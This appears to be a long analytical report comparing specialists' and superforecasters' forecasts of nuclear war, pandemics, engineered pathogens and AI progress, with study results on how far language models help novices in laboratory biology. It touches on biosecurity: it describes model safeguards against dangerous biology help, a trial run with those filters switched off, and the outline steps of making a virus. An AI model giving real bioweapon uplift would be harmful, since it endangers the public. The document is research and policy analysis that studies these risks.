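The results differed by many orders of magnitude, and by twenty for the probability of all-out nuclear war in one China scenario. If that scenario ran once a second, one person's estimate implies an all-out war after 11 seconds on average, and another's implies a wait of more than 2,000 times the age of the universe. Much of this spread comes from multiplying probabilities along a causal chain. Five steps at 10% each give one chance in 100,000, and five steps at 1% each give one in ten billion, so people who agree on the steps but differ by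 a factor of ten on each will differ by a factor of 100,000 at the end.

They often disagreed about the steps too. In discussion, most participants stressed how hard it was to foresee the course of a crisis. Yet their estimates implied, on average, a 70% to 75% chance that an all-out war would follow the route they thought most likely, out of 16 possible routes. For each scenario, the group as a whole picked between five and eight different routes. Decades of study have given specialists many detailed accounts of how a nuclear war might unfold, but little evidence for choosing between them.

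Participants were closer to Samotsvety than to Scoblic on whether a nuclear war would spread. In about two-thirds of cases, their estimates implied that the fighting was most likely to stop after the adversary's first nuclear use and least likely to reach a US state. The scenarios were not about Ukraine, but the responses suggest that being informed does not necessarily lead people to share Scoblic's pessimism about escalation.

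The Carnegie Endowment found no relationship between people's field and their estimates. This does not contradict the fivefold gap in the 2024 study, because a fivefold difference would not be detectable with 36 people split between three conflicts and answers ranging over many orders of magnitude. Some specialists had also never worked with conditional probabilities before the exercise, and making the jumps optional may have steered people towards a steady climb.

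The professions did differ in how long they expected a war to last. Nuclear specialists generally thought events would move fast, and some said that a one-year limit on the questions would barely have changed their answers. Forecasters mostly expected a slower conflict and said that the limit would have lowered theirs. Generalists may therefore give lower numbers on questions with short deadlines partly because they expect the same war to take longer.

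## Pandemics and engineered pathogens

Plague, smallpox and influenza killed huge numbers of people long before anyone could alter a pathogen, so forecasters can count natural pandemics in centuries of records, but they have almost no cases of pandemics that started with an engineered pathogen.

In the XPT, superforecasters and specialists in biological risk gave similar forecasts for the worst natural pandemics but very different ones for extinction, where engineered pathogens matter most. According to Williams's *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, the median superforecaster gave a 1% chance that a natural pathogen would cause a catastrophe by 2100, and the median specialist gave 0.85%. The superforecasters gave lower figures than the specialists on the other questions about biological catastrophe and extinction.

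### Counting plagues

The XPT's teams also discussed a smaller disaster, in which a natural pathogen kills more than 1% of humanity within five years instead of more than 10%. Today that would mean about 80 million deaths, far more than COVID-19 caused. The teams most often put the base rate at 0.3% to 0.35% a year, Williams reports, or about one such pandemic every 300 years. The formula for extending a yearly rate gives these probabilities for the 78 years from 2022 to 2100:

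- at 0.3% a year, 1 − 0.997⁷⁸ = 21%
- at 0.35% a year, 1 − 0.9965⁷⁸ = 24%

Several teams gave a range of about 20% to 24%. Astral Codex Ten starts from roughly 25% a century and also arrives at 20%. The result still depends on which centuries and epidemics a forecaster counts, and on uncertain historical death tolls. The teams' yearly rates were mostly between 0.1% and 0.5%, which would give a range of 7.5% to 32%.

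The forecasters then adjusted the number for what has changed. The risk is higher because people travel faster and farther, populations are ageing, and climate change and new farmland may bring more animal diseases into contact with people. Antibiotics, vaccines, disease surveillance and better general health lower it. One team noted that many of the worst epidemics happened when a disease reached people with no immunity to it, as smallpox did in the Americas. Most diseases have already spread between continents because the world is now so connected, so a comparable disaster would probably need a pathogen that is new to humans.

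Teams often listed these considerations without saying how much weight each should get. The median forecasts were below the figure implied by the historical record, so most forecasters evidently thought medicine had lowered the risk more than travel had raised it. Specialists and generalists could start from the same historical count, so they had little to disagree about except how much to adjust it.

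### When the count is close to zero

For biological weapons and laboratory accidents, the teams could not agree on what to count. Some wanted to count only confirmed attacks, while others included suspected attacks or cases where a group would have used a weapon if it had been able to get one. Most counted only events that would have met the question's definition, which gave a base rate of zero for nearly every question about weapons.

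The main exception was an attack by a state that kills at least 1,000 people, because Japan used biological weapons against China during the Second World War. Some teams also counted the siege of Caffa in 1346, when a Mongol army is said to have thrown plague victims' bodies into the city. If that attack brought the Black Death to Europe, biological warfare has already killed many millions of people, but several historians doubt that the attack made much difference. Laboratory leaks are also hard to count, because people may never agree on whether a leak caused an outbreak. The organisers therefore planned to have a panel estimate the probability, and to count a 30% chance as 0.3 of a leak.

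Because they had so few cases to count, the teams argued about causes. Most thought technology would allow more people to make dangerous pathogens, and several thought attack would be easier than defence. Sceptics replied that a disease is a poor weapon because it can't be aimed and may infect the attacker's own population. Others suggested that a state without nuclear weapons might want a pathogen as a deterrent, or that a group might want to kill everyone.

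The XPT's organisers kept questions about biological catastrophe and extinction out of the team discussions because written arguments might have given someone dangerous ideas. Participants answered these questions only in surveys before and after the tournament, so the two groups never debated their estimates. In the second survey, the median superforecaster put the chance of extinction from any pathogen by 2100 at 0.012%, and the median specialist put it at 1.01%, about 84 times as high. Nearly all of the specialists' figure comes from engineered pathogens.

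Only seven of the original 14 specialists answered that survey. The median of seven answers is the fourth highest, so replacing one or two respondents could have changed it a lot. Of the original 14, six worked on health security, one on synthetic biology and one on bioengineering. The specialists' estimate was still only a third of the one in Toby Ord's *The Precipice*, which put the chance of an existential catastrophe from engineered pathogens at 3.3% by 2120.

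The 84-fold gap is puzzling because the groups gave fairly similar answers about the ways a disaster could begin, such as a laboratory leak, an attack by a state or an attack by a terrorist group. The specialists even expected fewer international health emergencies than the superforecasters. Williams suggests that one or both groups may not have connected their overall estimates with their estimates for each pathway. The specialists may also have had other pathways in mind, such as an AI system releasing a pathogen.

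The size of the events may explain more. The questions about attacks covered 1,000 or 100,000 deaths, and the larger number is about one person in 80,000. Two people can agree about how often attacks of that size will happen and still disagree about whether anyone could build a pathogen that kills almost everybody. The teams' notes include a dispute over how hard it is to engineer a sufficiently lethal virus. The superforecasters' medians for natural and engineered catastrophes total 1.8%, so their 0.012% for extinction implies that about 0.7% of biological catastrophes would end in extinction. The same calculation gave 2% for nuclear weapons and 18% for AI.

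### The superforecasters in February 2020

Forecasters of COVID-19 case counts could check their predictions within weeks. On 28 January 2020, when the World Health Organization (WHO) had reported 2,798 cases, Good Judgment Inc. asked on its public forecasting site how many would be reported by 20 March. The highest of the five possible answers was "more than 200,000". Good Judgment Open's *How many total cases of Wuhan coronavirus (2019-nCoV) will have been reported* (2020) records that this answer proved correct on 19 March, a day early.

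On 20 February, the superforecasters gave the correct answer a 3% chance, according to *New blog*, a notice from Cambridge's Winton Centre for risk communication. Two weeks later they had not changed their minds. By 13 March they had raised the chance to only 13% and put 86% on the bracket from 100,000 to 200,000, as Eurasia Group's *Superforecaster Fridays* (2020) reported. The 13 March forecast scores about 1.5 on the Brier scale, where 2 is the worst possible score.

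The reported total was a poor guide in February because it combined two different outbreaks. About 75,000 of the cases were in China, where new infections were falling, and only about 1,000 were elsewhere, so the total was growing slowly. But in an uncontained epidemic, each infected person infects more than one other, so new cases are proportional to existing ones and the outbreak keeps doubling. The table shows what would happen by 20 March, 29 days later, if the Chinese total stayed at 75,000 and the 1,000 cases elsewhere kept doubling steadily.

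| Cases outside China double every | Outside China on 20 March | World total |
|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 18,000 | 93,000 |
| 6 days | 29,000 | 104,000 |
| 5 days | 56,000 | 131,000 |
| 4 days | 152,000 | 227,000 |
| 3 days | 813,000 | 888,000 |

The total passes 200,000 if cases double every 4.2 days or faster. On these assumptions, a 3% forecast meant being 97% sure that cases would double more slowly. Few countries were testing widely, so nobody could have known the rate that precisely, and a small error in it changes the total severalfold. A forecaster who thought anything from three to seven days was plausible should have given far more than 3%. The calculation shows how wide the range of outcomes was, but not that 200,000 cases were likely, because governments might have contained the outbreak, as they had contained SARS in 2003.

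By 5 March, cases outside China had grown about fourteenfold in two weeks, doubling every 3.7 days. The superforecasters' confidence in the 100,000 to 200,000 bracket nevertheless peaked at 96% in early March. In a note of 13 March, Eurasia Group extended the latest daily increases in a nearly straight line and got about 190,000 cases by 20 March, though it warned that faster growth could easily take the count past 200,000. The count reached 200,000 on 19 March. It would have done so on 23 March with 7,000 new cases every day, and on 18 March if cases outside China had kept growing by nearly a fifth a day, as they just had.

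Law (2020), in *'Superforecasters' Are Making Eerily Accurate Predictions About COVID-19*, counted the same forecast as a success, because in early February the superforecasters had predicted 100,000 to 200,000 cases and the world passed 200,000 only a day before the deadline. They deserve some credit, since they expected the count to grow at least 36-fold from its January level, but they left too little probability for anything worse. Good Judgment Open's question *How many fatalities caused by the Wuhan coronavirus (COVID-19)* (2020) had a similar flaw. It asked on 21 February about deaths by 1 June, and its highest answer was "more than 5,500", which the world passed by 15 March.

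Slate Star Codex's *A Failure, But Not Of Prediction* (2020) argues that the pandemic was hard to predict, noting that the stock market reached a record high on 12 February. It says the real failure was treating a modest chance of disaster as no chance at all, when even a 10% chance was reason enough to prepare. That is a good argument about what governments should have done, but it doesn't justify the 3% forecast, which was too confident in the wrong answer even for an event that was hard to predict. A government that relied on that forecast would have had less reason to act.

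### Where the specialists went wrong

Disease modellers underestimated case counts early in the COVID-19 pandemic. From February to May 2020, 41 modellers answered weekly surveys about the American outbreak, about 19 of them each week. McAndrew and Reich (2022), in *An expert judgment model to predict early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic*, found that in the first four surveys, the modellers' combined forecast for the end of the same week was on average 51% too low. UnHerd reports a larger miss from a survey of specialists on 16 and 17 March. Their average forecast was 20,000 confirmed US cases by 29 March, but the actual count was 122,653. Only three of the specialists had given a worst case that included that number.

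The modellers did much better on the eventual death toll. On 16 March, when fewer than 100 Americans had died, their combined forecast gave a 66% chance of more than 100,000 deaths by the end of the year and a 45% chance of more than 250,000. The actual total was 336,802. Such a forecast follows from an estimate of how many people would catch the virus and what share of them would die. For example, if a fifth of 330 million Americans caught it and 0.5% of those died, there would be 330,000 deaths. No one could have got that forecast by extending the recent death count. A computer model that the federal government was using in late March predicted 81,000 deaths.

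The modellers' weekly forecasts also improved, with an average error of only 2.5% from the fifth survey on. On 9 March, the organisers had begun sending participants feedback on their earlier predictions, which probably helped, although the epidemic also became easier to measure as testing spread.

Expertise made a clearer difference when researchers compared experts with laypeople. In April 2020, Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter asked 140 British experts and 2,086 laypeople for four estimates, reported in *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?* (2021). The experts were mostly statisticians, mathematical modellers and clinicians, and included 19 epidemiologists. The table gives the median estimates, including those of the quarter of laypeople who scored highest on a numeracy test.

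| Estimate for the end of 2020 | Outcome | Experts | Numerate laypeople | All laypeople |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK deaths | 75,346 | 30,000 | 25,000 | 20,000 |
| UK infections | 6.4 million | 4 million | 800,000 | 250,000 |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections, UK | 11.8 | 9.5 | 30 | 40 |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections, world | 4.55 | 10 | 30 | 50 |

(The outcomes for infections and death rates are themselves estimates.)

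The experts look only slightly better than laypeople when judged on deaths alone. Laypeople came fairly close because they greatly underestimated how many people the virus had infected and greatly overestimated the share of them it killed, and these errors largely offset each other. The experts understood both factors better, so new information about either one would have been more useful to them.

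Experts were still overconfident. Everyone also gave a range that they thought had a 75% chance of containing the answer. Depending on the question, the experts' ranges contained it 36% to 57% of the time, and the numerate laypeople's 10% to 27%. None of the laypeople had a forecasting record, so these results don't show how superforecasters would have compared.

Reasoning from exponential growth can also produce forecasts that are much too high. In 2014, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention warned that there could be a million cases of Ebola within months, according to Slate Star Codex, and there were about 30,000. Recchia and colleagues cite a review of published forecasts of that outbreak in which only 37% came within half of the true number of deaths. Four of the seven best-case forecasts were higher than the actual outcome. Exponential growth stops when people change their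 behaviour or governments act, and the growth rate doesn't show when that will happen. The warnings may have helped prompt those changes.

Later comparisons found little difference between human judgment and computer models. From January to June 2021, members of two public forecasting sites and 16 invited specialists predicted weekly US COVID-19 cases and deaths two or three weeks ahead. *Chimeric forecasting* (McAndrew, Codi and colleagues, 2022) compared their forecasts with those of 46 computer models. Individual people did slightly worse than individual models, but the combined human forecast was about as good as the combined models. Adding the human forecasts to the models improved predictions of cases but not of deaths. In *Aggregating human judgment probabilistic predictions of COVID-19 transmission, burden, and preventative measures* (Codi, Luk and colleagues, 2022), the average error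 on cases was about 33% for both people and models. On deaths it was 7% for people and 10% for models.

Bosse, Abbott and colleagues (2022), in *Comparing human and model-based forecasts of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland*, also found that people forecast cases better than models did, but that models forecast deaths better. These studies mostly pooled specialists with other volunteers, so we can learn little from them about which group was better. McAndrew and colleagues add that US cases and deaths were mostly falling during their study, so it remains unclear how people and models would compare when an outbreak is growing quickly.

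### Language models and biological weapons

COVID-19 forecasters learned of their mistakes within weeks, but forecasts about engineered pandemics may never be tested. The Forecasting Research Institute tried to address this by asking people how particular advances in AI would change their estimates, because some of those advances would come soon enough to observe.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports a 2025 study of 46 specialists and 22 top generalist forecasters. Most of the specialists had doctorates, and 27 had expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology. Participants estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, by accident or on purpose, and then estimated it again under different assumptions about language models.

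| Assumption | Median specialist's estimate |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI allows half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards | 0.4% |

The generalists' results were similar. The two groups' forecasts of extinction by 2100 had differed 84-fold in the XPT, but here they were forecasting a much smaller disaster in a single year, from the same specific assumptions. This fits the idea that they disagree mostly about the most extreme outcomes.

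Under the safeguards, AI companies would keep their models' inner workings private and block attempts to trick the models into giving dangerous help, and the law would require sellers of synthetic DNA and RNA to check their customers and orders. The median specialist thought these measures would remove about nine-tenths of the added risk.

The specialists' median estimate of risk was higher if AI did well on a test than if it was already helping half of non-experts make a virus, even though a good test result is only a sign that AI might give such help. The difference is small and the medians come from separate questions, but it suggests that the estimates are rough.

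The troubleshooting test was the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks how to fix experiments that have gone wrong. Most participants expected AI to match the best virologists on it only after 2030. The institute then ran the test with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and found that OpenAI's o3 model had reached that level in April 2025, within months of the survey. Specialists and generalists had both forecast a date about five years too late.

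If the participants had followed their own answers, their estimate of the yearly risk would then have risen from 0.3% to about 1.5%. Later that year the institute surveyed 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists, and their median estimate for 2028 was again 0.3%. The event was defined slightly more broadly, to include outbreaks that cost $1 trillion, which should if anything have raised the figure. The people were partly or wholly different, and some may not have known about the test result. Even so, the result is a reason to be careful with forecasts of how people will change their minds, because an event that sounds decisive in a survey may seem less so once it has happened.

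### A test of one step

The argument that AI makes engineered pandemics more likely has several steps. Someone must want to cause one, choose a pathogen, get the materials, make the pathogen in a laboratory and release it, and then the disease must spread. Passing a written test suggests that a model knows how to help with the laboratory work, but not that a beginner using it will succeed.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested that step in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They gave 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, eight weeks in a laboratory. Half could use only the internet, and the other half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters against dangerous biology questions switched off. The tasks resembled the steps of building a virus from its genetic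 sequence, and participants did them with harmless materials and no human help. The main measure was whether they completed the three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus.

Four of the 77 people with language models (5.2%) completed all three tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The group with models did better on four of the five individual tasks, most clearly in growing cells, where 69% succeeded compared with 55%, and got further through nearly every procedure. But the models often gave wrong DNA sequences and reagents for the assembly task, and both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single model. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that the models made success about 1.4 times as likely on a typical task, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6 times.

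So few people succeeded that the main result, no significant difference, is weak evidence, counting against a large effect but hardly at all against a moderate one. A trial like this would have found a significant difference 73% of the time if the models had tripled the odds of completing the core tasks, but only 36% of the time if they had doubled the odds. If the models had no effect, it would have found no significant difference about 95% of the time. That result is therefore 3.5 times as likely if the models had no effect as if they tripled the odds (0.95 / 0.27), but only 1.5 times as likely as if they doubled the odds (0.95 / 0.64).

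The same 77 people had forecast the trial before seeing its results. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, report these medians for completing the three core tasks:

| Group | Internet only | With language models |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 | 12% | 27% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

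The superforecasters' forecasts were closest, followed by the biosecurity experts' and then those of the virologists, who knew the most about the work. The virologists mainly misjudged how hard the tasks would be for beginners. They expected the models to add 10 percentage points, close to the superforecasters' 8. People who have grown cells for years may have forgotten how many mistakes can kill them. The groups were small and the differences between them were not statistically significant, but the superforecasters came out lowest in more than three-quarters of the resamples that Parry and colleagues drew to allow for chance.

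Three months later, 65 of the 77 answered again, knowing the results. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of the risk of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, and the range of answers narrowed considerably. The change was small for such a surprising result, but the trial covered only one step. The organisers supplied the laboratory and the materials, and participants did the tasks separately instead of completing one project from start to finish. The trial is also weak evidence of how much AI would help a trained biologist, who can spot a wrong answer and ask a better question. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the trial as a worst-case estimate, partly because newer models make fewer mistakes with DNA sequences.

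Participants also said how they would react if a repeat of the trial in 2026 went differently. If 25% of people with language models completed the tasks and only 5% of the others did, the median estimate of the outbreak risk would rise to 0.7%. They expected a lower success rate for people using language models, with a median forecast of 7% in 2026 and 11% in 2030. Forecasters had underestimated how quickly models would improve on a written test and overestimated what beginners could do with them, so it is hard to know whether these forecasts are too high or too low.

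## How both groups' forecasts of AI progress have turned out

Nobody will know before 2100 which group was right about extinction, but some of the XPT's questions about AI resolved within three years. On those questions, both groups underestimated progress, and the superforecasters underestimated it more.

### Four early results

In September 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute published its scoring of the 38 XPT questions with known outcomes. Four of them were about what AI systems would be able to do. Three of these were about the best AI scores on the standard tests MATH (competition mathematics for school pupils), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on dozens of academic subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long passages of text). The fourth was about when AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad (the leading contest for secondary-school pupils). AI systems reached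 the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

| Result | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Each figure is the probability a group gave to the actual outcome, so higher is better. If the four questions were independent, multiplying the probabilities would give all four outcomes together a 0.2% chance under the specialists' forecasts and a 0.003% chance under the superforecasters', which would favour the specialists by about 65 to 1.

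But the questions were not independent, because general improvements in AI probably drove all four results. If the results were certain to occur together, the chance of all four would equal the chance of the least likely one, which was 8.6% for the specialists and 2.3% for the superforecasters. That favours the specialists by less than 4 to 1. This lower ratio is probably closer to the truth, so the four results are moderate evidence that the specialists had a better idea of how fast AI was moving. Still, the specialists did not foresee that pace, since their forecasts gave all four results together a chance of at most 8.6%, however closely the results were linked.

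### Where the specialists were further off

Climate technology went the other way. Both groups expected faster progress than occurred, and the specialists' errors were larger:

| In 2024 | Superforecasters | Specialists | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, per kg | $4.50 | $3.50 | $7.50 |
| Carbon dioxide captured directly from the air, million tonnes | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.01 |

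The superforecasters' forecast for carbon capture was 32 times too high, and the specialists' was 60 times too high. The climate and AI specialists were mostly different people, but both groups expected faster change than the superforecasters did. Both may tend to expect a lot from the technology they study, which helped their forecasts for AI and hurt them for hydrogen. Software can also spread much faster than hydrogen plants, so the AI specialists may have had good reasons for their optimism that the climate specialists lacked. Two technologies are too few to tell which explanation is right.

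Over all 38 questions, superforecasters were about as accurate as specialists answering questions in their own fields. The institute measured accuracy in standard deviations, a unit of how widely scores are spread, which let it combine questions about dollars, tonnes and dates. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament were not significantly different statistically. They were 0.18 standard deviations apart, roughly the distance between the 50th and 57th percentiles. Educated members of the public were 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, at about the 3rd percentile.

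Individual participants in both groups did worse than two simple rules, the no-change forecast and the trend forecast. The institute explains that many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen, or about quantities that change slowly. A forecaster can do well on such questions by expecting little to change. On the three AI tests, however, a no-change forecast would have been further off than either group, because scores rose more than both expected. An average over 38 questions can therefore favor forecasts of little change, even if they are far off on the few questions where a lot changes.

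The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's forecast. There was weak evidence that these medians beat the no-change forecast, but none that they beat the trend forecast. For someone choosing whom to consult, asking several people probably matters more than whether they are specialists or superforecasters.

The institute also divided participants into quarters by accuracy and compared their estimates of the risks by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and estimated risk were all close to zero, but this is limited evidence that the two are unrelated. With so few questions, luck makes up a good part of anyone's score, enough to hide a modest link. Few of the questions were about AI, so a participant could also earn a good score without understanding it.

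### Other forecasts up to 2025

The same bias had already appeared in a smaller contest, in which the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt collected forecasts of AI test scores from 2021 and compared them with the results. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, reports that progress on tests such as MATH landed in "the far right tail" of what both specialists and superforecasters had predicted. Superforecasters on Hypermind, a forecasting platform, underestimated it most. Steinhardt's own forecasts and those of the Metaculus crowd were the best calibrated. By the second year, machine-learning researchers' forecasts had improved, but the superforecasters' were still too low.

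People who expect fast AI progress have not consistently underestimated or overestimated it. At the turn of 2025, the website AI Digest asked 421 people to forecast AI developments that year, and Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their answers with the outcomes. Most had worked in or studied AI, usually for five years or less. Half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030, and three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that this would lead to something as bad as human extinction. Their views were far closer to those of worried specialists than to those of the XPT's superforecasters.

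| Measure for 2025 | When asked | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics problems) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
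| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

Their forecasts for FrontierMath were almost exact, helped by news around the time of the survey that OpenAI's o3 model had reached 24%. Their forecasts were too high on software repair and too low on hacking. The largest error was on revenue, where even these forecasters expected barely half of what the companies achieved. OpenAI also raised its rating of the chemical and biological danger from its models from medium to high, which the forecasters had given only a 30% chance.

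Forecasts of faster progress could still be wrong. Metaculus' question *Will an AI achieve >85% performance on the FrontierMath benchmark before 2026* resolved no. Epoch AI found that people who expected human-level machines by 2030 forecast higher test scores than those who expected them later, but were no more accurate overall. One year of results does little to settle the argument over when machines will replace workers, because someone can expect rapid gains on tests and still think those gains are a poor guide to that date.

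### A monthly panel

The institute's largest attempt to build a better record is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which began in June 2025 and is planned to run for three years. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 specialists, made up of highly cited AI scientists, economists, technical staff at leading AI companies and policy researchers. The organisers sought people whom governments would be likely to consult. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions. Unlike in the XPT, everyone answers nearly all of the questions on their own, which will make the groups easier to compare once the outcomes are known.

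In the first three surveys, the two groups mostly agreed. Of the 68 forecasts for which a higher or lower number clearly meant more AI progress, 69% showed no statistically significant difference between superforecasters and specialists. Superforecasters expected less progress than specialists in 26% of the 68 and more in 4%. Specialists' forecasts did not differ detectably by profession. Economists, for example, were not noticeably more sceptical than people working at AI companies.

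The largest disagreement was about self-driving cars, which provided 0.27% of American ride-hailing trips at the end of 2024. The median specialist expected 20% by the end of 2030 and the median superforecaster expected 8%. Reaching 20% requires the share to double every year, and reaching 8% requires it to grow by about 76% a year. Waymo, the leading operator, had recently been growing faster than either rate. Optimists relied on this trend, and one specialist who projected Waymo's fleet forward at 2.3 times a year got 18% of all trips. Sceptics replied that the technology had always seemed closer than it was, and made the causal argument that cars trained in sunny cities would struggle with snow.

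Superforecasters expected drugs discovered with AI to account for 45% of sales of recently approved American drugs in 2040, while specialists expected 25%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) reports that the groups gave similar forecasts for 2027 and 2030. Many sceptical respondents cited the decade or so that a drug usually needs to win approval.

The panel read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030 and estimated what share of the panel would choose each scenario in 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI matches or surpasses the best people in most fields, runs companies and does years of research in weeks. Specialists gave this scenario 23% on average and superforecasters gave it 14%. These widely quoted figures are easy to misread as probabilities of rapid progress. Someone who is sure that progress will be moderate, but expects a quarter of the panel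 to call it rapid, should answer 25% for the rapid scenario. The Forecasting Research Institute first presented the answers as probabilities of the scenarios and corrected this after readers objected, according to comments under its *Introducing LEAP*.

### What happened in 2026

Mathematics provides the clearest test so far of the panel's early forecasts. In August and September 2025, the panel estimated the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. Mathematicians had solved one of the seven in the 25 years since the prizes began, a rate of 4% a year. The table compares the median specialist's forecast with the chance, at that rate, that anyone would solve another, with or without AI.

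| By the end of | Median specialist | Past rate, solved by anyone |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 10% | 9% |
| 2030 | 20% | 19% |
| 2040 | 60% | 46% |

Superforecasters and the public gave similar answers. Their typical forecast up to 2030 was about what someone who knew the record but had never heard of AI would give. In November 2026, an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis settled one of the six remaining Millennium Prize Problems.

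Many of the low forecasters had cited the record of one problem solved in 25 years. Others had argued that language models recombine what they have learned and so cannot produce the new ideas such problems require. One mathematician on the panel wrote that current AI did not seem able to do this kind of creative work at all. In June 2025 the president of the institute that awards the prizes had said that "we're very far away" from AI saying anything serious about them. The base rate and the specialists' mechanistic argument both pointed in the wrong direction. High forecasters had mostly relied on the speed of recent progress and on Google DeepMind's statement that it was close to solving a different problem.

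The forecast for 2027 may still count as correct. The prize rules require at least two years between publication and an award, so the earliest possible award here is in late 2028. Several panelists gave low figures for that reason, so a low forecast for 2027 did not always reflect doubts about AI.

Progress on FrontierMath was even faster. In mid-2025, when the best model scored below 30% on its first three tiers, the median specialist expected a score of 75% by the end of 2030, and only 23% of specialists expected 90% or more. Some of the sceptics about the Millennium problems pointed out that models solved fewer than 10% of the problems in Tier 4, the hardest. In September 2026, more than four years before the end of the forecast period, the news site QbitAI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a revised version of Tier 4, and that Epoch AI, which runs the test, considered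 the tier saturated.

These results show that the panel as a whole was too cautious about mathematics. They do not favour either group on the Millennium question, because both gave nearly the same forecast.

### Who changed their minds

The two groups' forecasts have also moved closer together since 2025. In April and May 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute repeated a question about how important AI will be by 2040, on a scale where 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. The superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and the specialists' from 7.86 to 8.06, according to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), so the gap halved in nine months. Frequent revision was the habit that best predicted accuracy among the Good Judgment Project's volunteers, and it seems to have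 helped here.

Superforecasters now expect some milestones earlier than specialists do. The panel defined artificial general intelligence as affordable AI that outperforms nine out of ten professionals at almost all non-physical work. Both groups gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree it existed before 2100. Assuming this happens, the median superforecaster expected it in 2047 and the median specialist in 2050. In the XPT, which used a different definition, the superforecasters expected advanced AI 14 years later than the specialists did.

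Both groups remained cautious about the next few months. METR, an evaluation organisation, measures the length of the longest software task that a model completes 80% of the time, in hours of a human expert's time. The figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. Specialists expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, and superforecasters expected 3.5. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Specialists expected the figure to reach eight hours in 2030, and superforecasters expected this in 2028. AI systems now often complete day-long software tasks, so the specialists' date already looks late.

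In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute announced in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several AI systems were statistically level with superforecasters on its own test. Good Judgment Inc., which sells superforecasters' predictions, disagreed, pointing out in *Not So Fast* that the test compares new AI systems with forecasts that people made in 2024. The company had already objected, in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026), to the institute's summary of a LEAP survey on when AI would overtake superforecasters.

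*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) avoids the problem of old human forecasts by comparing a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of ten AI systems in a live contest on Metaculus. The AI team trailed by 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025, by 1.25 in spring 2026 and by 0.26 in summer 2026, which is a statistical tie. Four of the professionals still beat every individual AI system. The forecaster Robert de Neufville wrote in 2025 that language models could not compete with the best people on political questions. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he withdraws that view, partly because models had begun to solve important open problems in mathematics.

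### From capability to catastrophe

These outcomes all concern how quickly AI becomes capable and how widely people use it. They are mainly evidence about Carlsmith's first premise, on which the groups were already close. They don't show whether a serious failure would end with humanity permanently losing power, the question on which the groups disagreed most.

A faster pace should still raise estimates of the danger. In May and June 2026 the panel forecast the chance that AI would cause the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within five years, assuming either slow or rapid progress up to 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the specialists' medians:

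| AI catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

In the XPT, the AI specialists had put the same risk by 2100 at 12% and the superforecasters at 2.13%, without assuming any particular rate of AI progress. The newer panel's specialists put it at almost 12% only if AI soon matches the best people at nearly everything, and at about 2% if progress is slow. Because the newer panel is much broader, this suggests that some of the XPT's gap came from which specialists the organisers recruited. It also means that someone who becomes convinced of rapid progress should take the risk more seriously, whichever group they trust.

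The table's two columns differ by a factor of five for 2100, and nobody has been able to check that factor. Both sides agreed that rapid progress leaves governments less time to adapt, but they disagreed about whether smaller disasters would prompt governments to act before a larger one killed hundreds of millions of people.

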